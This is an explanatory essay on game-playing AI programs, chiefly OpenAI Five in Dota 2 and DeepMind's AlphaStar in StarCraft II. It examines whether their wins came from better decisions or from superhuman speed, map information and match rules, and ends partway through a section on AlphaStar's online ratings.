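Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG was impressed but not convinced that Five was unbeatable. He thought his team would certainly win at least one of five more games and would be winning very reliably if it could play 50. He believed Five had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with the hidden parts of the map. OG never got to test this in a longer series.

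### Five couriers

At the exhibition, every player on both teams had a personal courier that opponents could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the couriers kept bringing healing items, so Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to return to base to recover.

Suppose an attacking hero can fight for 60 seconds before it needs healing, and the trip home and back takes 40 seconds. The hero spends 60% of its time attacking, so on average only three of the five heroes are attacking at any moment. If couriers deliver the healing, all five can stay. Defenders gain less from the deliveries because they are already close to home.

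Both sides had the same couriers, but only Five had learned to play with them. The human players had learned when to attack from playing the normal game, where heroes often have to retreat. Early attacks that would have been reckless in the normal game could be sound under the exhibition rules.

OpenAI began training Five with a single, vulnerable courier less than a week before The International, where Five lost both its games. The new rule may not be the reason, because other things changed too. The opponents were much stronger than the exhibition team, and a third party chose the heroes. When OpenAI changed the courier rule, it also removed some of the program's inputs, which it had labelled "cheating" observations.

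OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the losses, and the private match against Team Secret supports this. Five still had the extra couriers in that match, but lost two games out of three. Its win took 17 minutes, and each loss took more than twice as long. This fits Berner and colleagues' account of Five's early style, which won quickly but could not recover if it fell behind.

Later results show that a program could beat professionals without the extra couriers. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since The International mainly to using eight times as much computation for training. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had played there, but those games used a newer edition of Dota 2 that only the final version had trained on.

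Five also began to concentrate gold in its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and to avoid fights when it was behind. Its early tendency to give gold to support heroes therefore looks less like a discovery that experts had missed. Shared rewards may have contributed to that tendency. When *τ* is 1, 100 gold brings the same immediate reward whichever hero collects it, so the program has to learn from later fights which hero can use it best.

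The three wins with five couriers averaged 21 minutes, while the 12 with one courier averaged 31. This is consistent with the extra couriers having encouraged early attacks, but three games is a very small sample, and the later opponents were mostly stronger. The program had also trained for longer, and by the end a reward took about ten minutes to lose half its value, instead of five. Any of these changes could have led it to attack later.

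### Seventeen heroes

Dota 2 had 117 heroes, but Five could play only 18 of them at the exhibition and 17 against OG. Teams normally take turns choosing heroes before a game. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to make up the two teams, so Five could estimate its chance of winning with each one. With all 117 there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶, far too many to check. The small pool let Five choose its heroes by checking every combination, while its opponents relied on experience from games with many more heroes.

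The choice of heroes could decide a game. OpenAI (2018) reports that before the first exhibition game, human observers thought the teams were about even, but Five estimated its chance of winning at 95%. With the heroes the audience picked for the third game, its estimate was 2.9%.

But Five could win without choosing better heroes. It beat SG Esports twice when both sides had the same heroes. It also won three games, two against Team Lithium and one against SG Esports, with the line-ups chosen for The International.

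Five's strategies might not work in the full game, where opponents could pick from a hundred more heroes, some of which might be good at stopping an early group attack. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 heroes, but Five did not reach professional level with the new ones before the match against OG. OpenAI also banned illusions, which are copies of a hero that confuse opponents. Merlini thought this had helped Five, because it never had to guess which hero was real. But the players also heard that OpenAI had worried about Five controlling several units at once better than any human could, so the ban may have helped both sides.

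### Coordination, interface or judgement

Five's group attacks were probably strong in large part because its five copies coordinated well. The copies could not send each other messages, but they saw almost the same information and had trained together for thousands of years of game time. Blitz said Five felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". Dotabuff thought people could not match its coordination, including its ability to concentrate all its attacks on one target.

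Fast reactions seem to have mattered less. Before the exhibition, OpenAI increased Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, saw no change in how it played, and concluded that its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. But OpenAI gave no figures for this comparison, and Five could still see every visible unit's health and position at once. This makes it easier to coordinate an attack and judge whether it will succeed. Without a version of Five that had to look around the map like a human, there is no way to tell how much of its apparent confidence came from better judgement and how much from better information.

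In one exhibition game, MoonMeander was about to kill one of Five's heroes when a courier brought the hero a healing item, which it used immediately. MoonMeander told PC Gamer that no human could have done that. The match rules provided the extra courier and OpenAI's hand-written rules steered it, so the program's own contribution was using the item in time.

Early buybacks are the best candidate for a strategy that human experts had misjudged. A hand-written rule controlled buybacks until December 2018, when OpenAI gave Five control of them, so the ones against OG were learned. Five's measured skill began to rise faster around that time, but a major update to Dota 2 came a few days later, so the buybacks may not be the reason.

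The intermediate rewards may also have made buybacks more attractive. Five kept the reward for earning gold even after spending the gold, so a buyback did not immediately reduce its reward, and the revived hero could start earning more at once. The buyback would reduce its reward only later, if the team lost fights because it could afford fewer items.

A direct test of a buyback would be to play the game out repeatedly from the moment the hero died, as in a backgammon rollout, and compare results with and without the buyback. Berner and colleagues report no such test, and two wins against OG don't show whether the buybacks helped.

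## January 2019: StarCraft II and superhuman unit control

Unlike a Dota 2 player, who controls one hero, a StarCraft II player builds an economy and commands a whole army in real time. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, had beaten two professionals by ten games to none. AlphaStar built more workers than players thought sensible and massed a unit that its opponents knew how to beat. Players soon argued over whether it had made better decisions or had simply controlled its units better than any human could.

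### Workers, armies and attention

Choi, one of AlphaStar's designers, explains the basics of StarCraft II in the thesis *AlphaStar* (2020). Each player starts with a home base and a dozen workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, new bases, research and an army. A player loses when they have no buildings left. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units. AlphaStar and its opponents all played Protoss in these matches, so both sides could build the same units and buildings.

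Players call the economic side of the game macro and the moment-to-moment control of individual units micro, short for micromanagement. As in Dota 2, much of the map is hidden, so a player must scout to learn what the opponent is building.

The screen shows only a small part of the map, and players move this view, called the camera, to look elsewhere. A player directing a battle usually can't see their own workers. Planning, gathering information, reacting to surprises and carrying out the plan all compete for the player's attention. DeepMind's announcement of the program, *AlphaStar* (2019), calls this an "economy of attention". Even professionals run short of attention. Irpan quotes a commentator who points out that they lose track of their transport ships and forget to build new bases.

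A plan that needs close control therefore uses resources and also forces the player to neglect something else. When experts say that one unit beats another, they assume that people control both.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from recorded games, which was enough to win 95% of its games against one of StarCraft II's built-in computer opponents. DeepMind then ran a league in which many versions of the program played each other for 14 days. New versions branched off from existing ones, and the old ones stayed in the league as opponents so that later versions would not lose the ability to beat them. DeepMind gave some versions specific objectives, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit. A single version accumulated up to 200 years of playing time.

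For the matches, DeepMind drew versions of AlphaStar from the mix that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit, and used a different one in each game, so an opponent who found a weakness in one game could not count on finding it in the next.

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally played another race, Zerg, 5–0. After another week of training, it won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind considered one of the ten strongest Protoss players. The company kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa beat a new version in a live game.

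The match against MaNa shows that AlphaStar was probably the stronger player, but not by how much. A player who wins 55% of games will still win five in a row about 5% of the time. All ten games also took place on one map.

AlphaStar developed its unusual habits in the league. Early versions favoured risky surprise attacks, which later versions learned to beat. The strategies that replaced them included building extra workers and sacrificing two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the enemy's economy. These strategies had survived much competition, but only against other versions of AlphaStar, which had the same speed and view of the map.

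### Too many workers

Workers mine minerals from a row of patches next to the base. Two workers can share a patch without getting in each other's way much, but a third adds less. A normal base has eight patches, so the first 16 workers are efficient, the next eight are less so, and any beyond that add almost nothing. Professionals usually stop before the maximum and put the money into a second base, where new workers can mine at the full rate. AlphaStar kept adding workers even when this delayed its second base, which looked like a basic mistake in managing an economy.

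Irpan suggests that the spare workers were insurance against raids. Suppose each of the first 16 workers brings in 1 unit of income, and each further worker brings in half a unit. A raid then kills four workers:

| Workers before the raid | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 18 | 16 |

The player with 20 workers loses only half as much income and ends up a third richer than the other player. Spare workers can also move to the second base as soon as it is ready. But they cost money when the player has little, so they are worth building only if raids are common enough. AlphaStar trained against opponents that would give up two Oracles to kill workers, which may have made spare workers more valuable in its league than in human games.

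Neither DeepMind nor Irpan reports a comparison between versions of AlphaStar that overbuilt workers and otherwise similar versions that did not, so the ten wins are weak evidence that overbuilding helps. Irpan thought it was too early to say whether people should copy the habit. But unlike AlphaStar's way of fighting, it requires no unusual speed, and MaNa tried it himself in the live game.

### Stalkers against Immortals

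AlphaStar's main fighting unit was the Stalker, a ground unit that is available early in the game and can shoot at both ground and air units. Once a player researches Blink, Stalkers can teleport a short distance, which lets them jump in and out of a battle.

A counter is a unit or plan that normally beats another particular one. The counter to Stalkers is the Immortal, a sturdy ground unit that does extra damage to armoured targets such as Stalkers. A player who sees the opponent building Immortals would normally switch to something else, but AlphaStar often kept building Stalkers. Irpan wrote that it seemed to do so "in pure defiance of common sense".

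In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar's Stalkers faced an army with a strong group of Immortals. AlphaStar split the Stalkers into three groups, which attacked from different directions and pulled back before the Immortals could do much damage. It repeated this until all the Immortals were dead, and won the game.

### What control is worth

A badly damaged unit in StarCraft does as much damage per shot as a healthy one. *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2015) gives an example with marines, the basic human infantry. One healthy marine fights two marines that each have half their health. The total health on each side is equal, but the pair does twice as much damage. By the time the healthy marine has killed one of the pair, it is dead too, and the other survives.

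Ten units at half health are therefore better than five at full health and five dead. A player who pulls a unit back just before it dies preserves its firepower and forces the enemy to switch to a new target.

The effect can be large enough to overturn a counter. Consider two armies of ten units. Every unit has health *h* and does damage *d* per second. The first army withdraws each damaged unit in time, and the unit goes on firing from a safe place, so ten units are always firing. The second army has no such control and loses its units one after another. The first army does damage of 10*d* per second and has to get through total health of 10*h*, so the battle lasts

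*T = 10h / 10d = h / d*

The second army's firepower falls steadily from 10*d* to zero, an average of 5*d*. The damage it does over the whole battle is

*5d × T = 5h*

The first army started with total health of 10*h*, so it wins with all ten units alive and half its health left. If each enemy unit does *k* times as much damage, the first army loses 5*kh*. That is less than 10*h* when *k* is less than 2, so the first army still wins against units that do almost twice as much damage as its own.

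Without this control, both armies lose firepower as their units die. Lanchester's square law, the combat model that correctly predicted the victory of Eurisko's fleet, applies to this case. Let *a* be the number of units left in the first army and *b* the number left in the second, whose units do double damage. During the battle, the following quantity stays constant:

*2b² − a² = 2 × 10² − 10² = 100*

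When the first army is gone, *a* is 0 and *b* is √50, so the enemy wins with about seven of its ten units left. The units are the same in the other battle, but there the first army can win without losing any.

Control can also make up for smaller numbers. Against *n* uncontrolled units with the same health and damage as its own, the first army loses *n²h* / 20 health. This is less than its total of 10*h* for *n* up to 14, so ten well-controlled units can beat fourteen uncontrolled ones.

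These figures are upper limits on what control can do, because the calculation assumes that units can withdraw without penalty. Real units stop shooting while they move, a Stalker has to wait before it can Blink again, and the enemy can chase a damaged unit or trap it against a wall. The model also leaves out range and terrain, and it treats losses as gradual. If the first army instead kills one whole unit per second, the enemy units fire for a total of 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 unit-seconds, rather than 50. The first army then keeps 45% of its health and can withstand enemies that do about 1.8 times as much damage.

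The square law only approximates StarCraft battles. In simulated battles from the original StarCraft, Stanescu and colleagues got the best predictions with an exponent of about 1.56 instead of 2. With that exponent, larger numbers help slightly less, and the enemy with double damage finishes with 6.4 units instead of 7.1.

The advantage also depends on the opponent being unable to do the same. If both armies withdraw their units perfectly, neither loses firepower. The army that deals double damage then wins with half its health left, so Immortals are again a good counter to Stalkers.

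People cannot rely on this because it takes too many commands. Suppose the enemy's fire is strong enough to kill a Stalker every half second. Twice a second, the player has to pick a different Stalker out of a moving crowd and order it to Blink. At two commands each, that makes roughly 240 commands a minute before the player has aimed a shot or looked at the other two groups. For a player who can't keep this up, building Stalkers against Immortals is a mistake.

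### Automaton 2000

StarCraft players had known for years that perfect control could reverse the result of a battle. In 2011 two of them posted *Automaton 2000 micro bot*, a demonstration they had scripted in the game's map editor. In one scenario, 100 zerglings attacked 20 siege tanks. Zerglings are small, fast creatures that can only attack up close, and a tank's shell damages everything near where it lands. The zerglings destroyed all the tanks, and 19 zerglings survived.

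Tanks choose their targets predictably, so when a tank began to aim, the script worked out which zergling it would hit and moved the others away from that zergling. Suppose a shell kills five zerglings in a tight group but only one when they have scattered. The first volley from 20 tanks would kill all 100 zerglings in a bunched force, but 80 would survive to reach the tanks if they had scattered.

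In the other scenario, 20 marines faced 40 banelings, creatures that run up to their enemies and explode. The marines killed all of them without a loss. The script issued 8,000 commands per minute for the zerglings and 15,000 for the marines. The people who wrote it also tried the battles by hand and reported that they "failed horribly".

Automaton 2000 did not have to run an economy or decide what to build, and its opponents followed simple, known rules. It showed what the units could do under ideal control, but not how much of this a program could achieve in a full game against a professional.

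### How fast AlphaStar was

Players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in its matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar also took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to an event in the game, longer than a typical human reaction time. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, both in strategy and in battle, rather than faster clicking and reactions.

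Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair because AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision. Viewers had seen the on-screen counter reach 900 and then 1,500 actions per minute during battles. Those figures somewhat overstate its speed because the game counts some commands more than once, according to Oriol Vinyals, one of the AlphaStar team's leaders.

DeepMind's averages also had problems. Five days after the broadcast, the company updated its announcement to explain that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command while held down, and key settings that generated extra actions. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which excludes repeated and empty commands, were sometimes higher than either player's.

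The most careful examination of the recordings came from Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. He looked at what the players were doing when they were fastest. The second game against MaNa shows why this matters:

| | AlphaStar | MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM | 180 | 270 |
| Highest APM over five seconds | 495 | 615 |
| Activity at the peak | Fighting the battle that probably decided the game | Switching back and forth between his workers and his base early in the game |

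MaNa was faster than AlphaStar in raw speed, but his quickest actions changed almost nothing in the game. Korzekwa guesses that MaNa may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar was fastest when it was choosing targets, lifting enemy units off the ground and moving its own units out of danger. As an experiment, Korzekwa played one game himself with as many pointless commands as he could. His actions per minute (APM) rose from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

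Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's battles with 15 recorded games between fast professionals. Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM over five seconds. In combat, their peaks were usually between 200 and 350. Higher peaks tended to include economic commands that take little precision, such as holding down a key to produce many units at once. He could not find a clear case of a human exceeding 400 to 450 APM on combat commands alone.

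In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times. Its lowest peak in a win was just under 500 APM. One professional won a game without going above 215 APM in any battle that Korzekwa measured.

His method has weaknesses, most of which he points out himself. He is not an expert player, and he had to judge which moments counted as combat. His software could be wrong about the timing of a command by a few seconds, a large error when the measurements cover only five seconds. He also found his fast professionals by asking on a forum and may have missed faster ones. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between AlphaStar and the typical professional. The APM figures also leave out accuracy. A human who clicks that quickly will sometimes hit the wrong unit, while AlphaStar specified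 its target directly and could not misclick.

### Why a limit on speed did not prevent the bursts

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed and had asked professionals for advice on the limits. According to Irpan, AlphaStar could average at most 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. In numbers of actions, these limits are:

*600 × 5/60 = 50 actions in 5 seconds*

*400 × 15/60 = 100 actions in 15 seconds*

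*300 actions in 60 seconds*

The limits allowed AlphaStar to save its actions for when they mattered most. It could do very little for half a minute and then use 50 actions in the first few seconds of a battle. These three limits even allowed it to use all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM. The 350-millisecond delay was only an average, and AlphaStar chose how long to wait before looking at the game again, so it could respond faster during a fight.

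A limit of 600 APM over five seconds resembles what professionals reach, but they get there partly by repeating keys and issuing commands that do nothing. AlphaStar could reach the same rate with useful commands alone, though it didn't always do so. Vinyals said that it had picked up some pointless clicking from the human games it imitated, and issued unnecessary move orders. Korzekwa saw no such wasted actions in its fastest moments of combat.

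Irpan thinks the limits also explain why people were so annoyed. DeepMind had said that AlphaStar's speed was within human limits, so viewers expected it to play like a very good professional. He argues that nobody would have complained if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of actions per minute.

### Speed or decisions

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match against MaNa, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it. MaNa's assessment was similar. He said afterwards that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's game, that AlphaStar had won whenever the armies were about the same size, and that few games had depended on a crucial decision.

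But AlphaStar could not have won on speed alone. Choi points out that earlier StarCraft programs had not even beaten strong casual players, even though some issued tens of thousands of actions per minute. Good micro also involves judgement. AlphaStar had to decide within moments whether a group of Stalkers should attack or retreat, based on the units nearby, their positions and a guess about where the rest of the enemy's army was. Irpan was more impressed by these decisions than by how fast AlphaStar carried them out.

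In a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player called the whole debate about actions per minute misguided. The player argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so a faster player is a better one. This definition is reasonable, and professionals do beat amateurs partly by thinking faster, but it doesn't support DeepMind's conclusion that AlphaStar won because of its decisions and not its speed.

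DeepMind's averages rule out the explanation that AlphaStar won simply by acting faster than people throughout the game. They are not evidence against its critics' explanation, that it acted faster than people for a few seconds in each battle. The failure of earlier fast programs shows that AlphaStar also needed good decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions would have been enough at human speed.

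Surprise may have helped too. MaNa said he feared losing within the next minute when he saw AlphaStar preparing a large early army. He spent too much on defence and let his economy suffer. A human who built that kind of army would usually commit everything to the attack, but AlphaStar always kept enough of an economy to continue the game. MaNa also told DeepMind he had realised how much his own play depended on forcing human opponents into mistakes.

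With the massed Stalkers, AlphaStar's speed is hard to separate from its judgement. It learned which units to build while playing with its own level of control, so continuing to build Stalkers was a good decision partly because it could control them so well. DeepMind later tightened the limits for a new version. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the game was designed around human physical limits and that removing them changes its nature.

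### Seeing the whole map

In its ten wins, AlphaStar used what DeepMind calls the raw interface. Like OpenAI Five, it received the details of every visible unit without moving a camera, and it could give orders to its own units anywhere on the map. Parts of the map that a human could not have seen stayed hidden.

The raw interface saved AlphaStar the actions that people use to look around. It also made the three-sided attack in the fourth game much easier, because a human can't watch three groups at once if they are too far apart to fit on one screen. Exact health figures helped AlphaStar divide its fire so that it wasted few shots on units about to die.

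Irpan describes another advantage. In one game MaNa built Dark Templar, which are invisible except for a faint shimmer that a busy player can easily miss. The raw interface, however, listed a cloaked unit and its position. As soon as the Dark Templar came within range, AlphaStar started building Observers, which reveal invisible units.

DeepMind argued that the wider view was not decisive, partly because AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals. This is weak evidence of how much the view helped, since a human has to move the camera to make each switch and AlphaStar did not.

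The other argument was stronger. After the matches, DeepMind trained a version with a camera interface, which showed it only about one screen of the map at a time. To see or act anywhere else, it had to move the camera. On DeepMind's internal ranking, this version was almost as strong as a newly trained one with the raw interface. But the ranking was based on games against other versions of AlphaStar, and a human might attack in ways they did not.

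### Why AlphaStar lost the live match

On 24 January, MaNa played a prototype of AlphaStar that used the camera interface and had trained for only seven days. It massed Stalkers again and had the better economy for part of the game. MaNa then loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and threatened AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar sent its whole army home. MaNa repeatedly withdrew the transport, waited for the army to leave and returned, and each time AlphaStar sent the whole army back.

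A human player would probably have left a few units at home or built a Phoenix, a flying unit that can attack transports. AlphaStar kept building Oracles, which can't attack air units. While its Stalkers walked back and forth, MaNa assembled a larger force of Immortals. When he attacked, the Immortals beat the Stalkers, as players would conventionally expect.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss:

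1. The camera made the game harder for AlphaStar.
2. The prototype had not trained for long enough.
3. AlphaStar had always had weaknesses that a good player could exploit, and MaNa had now found one.

The prototype's play gives some support to the first. It seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to divide its army. With the raw interface, AlphaStar could always see what was happening both at its base and where its army was fighting, whereas the prototype had to remember whatever was off the screen.

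Some figures support the second. The prototype had trained for about as long as the versions that beat TLO, and those lost 94% of their league games against the versions that beat MaNa. But a gap this large between two programs may not carry over to a human opponent, because a newer version can learn to exploit an older version's habits that a person might never notice.

Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the more likely causes, but could not dismiss the third explanation. In training, AlphaStar learned to defend only against tactics that some other version had used. If no version had tried repeated raids with a transport, the versions that won in December might have been vulnerable to them too. By January MaNa also knew much more about how AlphaStar played.

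The change in result is weak evidence for any of the three. If the December versions had an 80% chance of beating MaNa in each game, they had about a one in three chance of winning all five, and would have had a one in five chance of losing a sixth even with the same camera and training.

Later games suggest that the weaknesses were real. From July 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously against people online, and Korzekwa looked at recordings shared by players who believed they had faced it. Their opponents trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept to plans that were plainly failing. By then AlphaStar was restricted to a camera view and had stricter limits on its speed, but it didn't need fast reactions to avoid blocking its own exit.

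## 2018 to 2026: giving machines human limits on speed and sight

Researchers can test whether a program's success depends on superhuman control by taking some of that control away and seeing whether it still wins. In 2018 and 2019 several teams gave game-playing programs slower reactions, fewer actions or a narrower view, then tested them against people. By 2026 researchers also faced the opposite problem, because general-purpose AI models are usually too slow to play real-time games well.

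### What each limit leaves out

A reaction delay makes a program act on information that is a fraction of a second old, but it does not make the program miss anything. A program with a delay of 200 milliseconds responds to a small event in the middle of a battle as quickly as to any other event, while a person might not notice it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Mike Cook, who pointed out that OpenAI Five interrupted spells in ways that seemed impossible for people, although its reaction time was supposedly human.

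A program with a limit on how fast it can give commands can still waste fewer of them than people do and save them for a fight, as AlphaStar's January matches showed. Reducing a program's pointing accuracy makes it miss some targets, but a fixed error rate only roughly imitates a person, whose aim gets worse with haste and tiredness.

A program with a restricted field of view has to use actions to look around. It can still process every unit within that view at once, while a person concentrates on one or two.

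Some programs receive the pixels on the screen, while others, like OpenAI Five and the January AlphaStar, receive a list of units, which saves them the work of recognising objects. Pixels are closer to what people see, but Canaan and colleagues note that a program using them can still judge much more accurately than a person can whether a target is within range. People have the advantage of being able to guess that they should collect a coin and avoid a fire in a game they have never played.

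### Quake III: better aim, familiar tactics

DeepMind tested some of these limits on agents that played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues gave their agents a first-person picture of 84 by 84 pixels and a simulated gamepad (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Thirty agents learned together, each playing about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps.

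The team then ran a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than a pair of humans. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. They took 258 milliseconds to respond to an opponent who came into view, compared with 559 for humans. But the coarse picture seems to have made distant targets difficult. Only 0.5% of the agents' tags were at long range, compared with 17% of the humans'.

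To see how much aim mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues made the agents miss more often and tested them against the game's built-in computer opponents. With roughly human accuracy, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people did. Slower tagging made no difference to their win rate up to an average response time of 375 milliseconds, but at 448 milliseconds the win rate fell to 85%.

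The researchers did not retrain the agents for these tests, so the agents could not adapt to the handicap. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, describe a better test, in which agents trained with a 267-millisecond delay from the start. If the agents otherwise responded as before, the delay would have raised their response time to about 525 milliseconds, close to the human figure. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them. The two sides made similar numbers of tags, but the agents picked up, captured and recovered more flags. Their advantage therefore came largely from where they went and when, rather than from winning more shootouts.

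Few of the agents' tactics would have surprised an experienced player. Like human players, the agents defended their base and waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Jaderberg and colleagues compared short stretches of play and found that the agents behaved most like humans after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. Some habits, such as following a teammate who was carrying the flag, appeared early and later became rarer.

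Despite the agents' speed, two professional games testers also learned to beat them on a single complicated map. The testers played it repeatedly, drew diagrams of the agents' usual routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. After six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

### An opponent that never rests

*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes a program built for one-against-one duels in the online game Blade & Soul. The researchers delayed its decisions by 230 milliseconds on average, which they say matches the reaction time of professionals. Both sides used the same type of character with the same skills. The program received exact data, including its distance from the opponent and how long until it could use each skill again.

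The team trained three versions. The aggressive one lost a little reward for every moment the fight lasted and for staying far from its opponent. The balanced version had smaller penalties, and the defensive one had none and cared more about its own health. Together they won 21 of 34 games against five professionals, or 62%:

| Version | Wins–losses |
|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 5–7 |
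| Defensive | 5–5 |

All three versions had the same delay, so reaction time does not explain why the aggressive version did so much better. The professionals partly explained it in interviews, saying that people often need a break between exchanges of blows and the aggressive version never allowed one. A person who tried to attack without pause would need breaks too, so constant attack may work well for the program but poorly for most people, even when both react equally fast. But the sample is small, and the two professionals who tested the program beforehand chose how many games to play against each version.

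### AlphaStar with a camera and 22 actions

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind presented in October 2019 played under several limits. Vinyals and colleagues worked out these conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft. They acknowledge that no definition of fairness is universally accepted for such games.

AlphaStar now had a camera and received full details only of units inside the camera's view. For visible enemy units elsewhere on the map, it received only the owner, type and position. Cloaked units appeared in its data only when inside the view. This removed much of the early warning the January version had received about MaNa's Dark Templar.

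AlphaStar's camera only roughly matched a human player's. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and could aim some commands outside its view more precisely than a person could. Inside the view it was less precise than a person, because it had to choose targets from a coarse grid. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals put its accuracy at about half the size of a medium unit.

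AlphaStar's reactions were delayed in two ways. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, after 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes after several seconds. If something happened halfway through an average wait, AlphaStar would respond about 295 milliseconds later (185 + 110).

AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second period. DeepMind counted camera moves towards this limit, although the game's own counter ignores them. But a single AlphaStar action could include choosing units, giving a command and setting a target, which the game can count as three actions. The limit therefore allowed up to 66 actions on the game's counter in five seconds, or 792 actions per minute.

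This limit still allowed excellent control in one place, but it made the January strategy of saving damaged Stalkers much harder to use in a three-sided attack. Suppose the enemy can kill one Stalker every half second. AlphaStar needs one action to select the endangered unit and teleport it to safety, so it needs 10 actions every five seconds and has 12 left for everything else. Doing this for three groups under equally heavy fire would take 30 actions, even without moving the camera.

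In its online games, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. Its highest peaks were also lower. As in January, repeated commands inflate the human figures.

TLO, who had lost to the earlier version, advised DeepMind on the new limits and approved them, though his approval was not independent because he was by then a co-author of the paper. He thought AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could achieve in theory. When he attacked in several places, it did not always notice everything.

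### Learning from opponents that look for flaws

AlphaStar's training league had also changed. In StarCraft, as in Stratego, a program that plays only against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies. The new league had three main agents, one for each race, which tried to beat everyone, and nine "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses. Three exploiters played only against the main agents, and the other six looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

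As before, old versions stayed in the league as opponents, and it created almost 900 players in 44 days. In half of its games, a main agent met one of these past players, usually one that it found difficult. If *x* is its chance of beating a given opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent was proportional to

*(1 − x)ᵖ*

where a larger *p* puts more weight on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2, suppose an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It then meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If it played all past opponents equally often, it could ignore a rare strategy that beat it, because one loss would hardly affect its average.

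Many exploiters used specialised strategies that beat some players and lost badly to others. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. The exploiters' strategies could therefore be useful in training without being good general strategies.

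In a simplified experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a likely effect of the exploiters, a gap that AlphaStar had left in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged with a single unit. Vinyals attributed this to training in general but especially to the exploiters, which would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall.

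### Why AlphaStar still needed human games

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, but StarCraft II has far more possible actions, and trying something new often makes an agent play worse. For example, an agent that already fights well with ground units loses if it builds aircraft before it can control them, so it learns to avoid aircraft. To discover that aircraft can be useful, it would have to get thousands of steps right by chance.

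Vinyals and colleagues first trained each agent to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During later training, agents lost reward when their choices differed too much from those of the imitation-trained version. In some games, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a human player's sequence of buildings and units. The team turned off these sequences for the online matches, so AlphaStar chose its own strategies.

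In the simplified experiment, an agent that learned without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of StarCraft II's easiest built-in opponent. With all the human data, it reached 1,540.

Imitation also kept AlphaStar's play closer to human play. Vinyals and colleagues believe this is why AlphaStar rarely seemed to exploit its ability to select units and aim outside the camera's view. Some professionals still found its strategies strange. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, whom DeepMind had consulted, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how many of the game's possibilities professionals had really explored. His comment suggests that AlphaStar's odd play had causes besides superhuman speed. However, DeepMind chose the quotation for its own announcement, and Schwimer did not name a particular strategy.

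### A Grandmaster, but not unbeatable

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Its final version was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. The version trained only to imitate human games already ranked above 84% of those players.

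These ratings can be turned into estimated chances of winning. For players with well-established ratings *r₁* and *r₂*, Blizzard's model gives the first player's chance as approximately

*Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568)*

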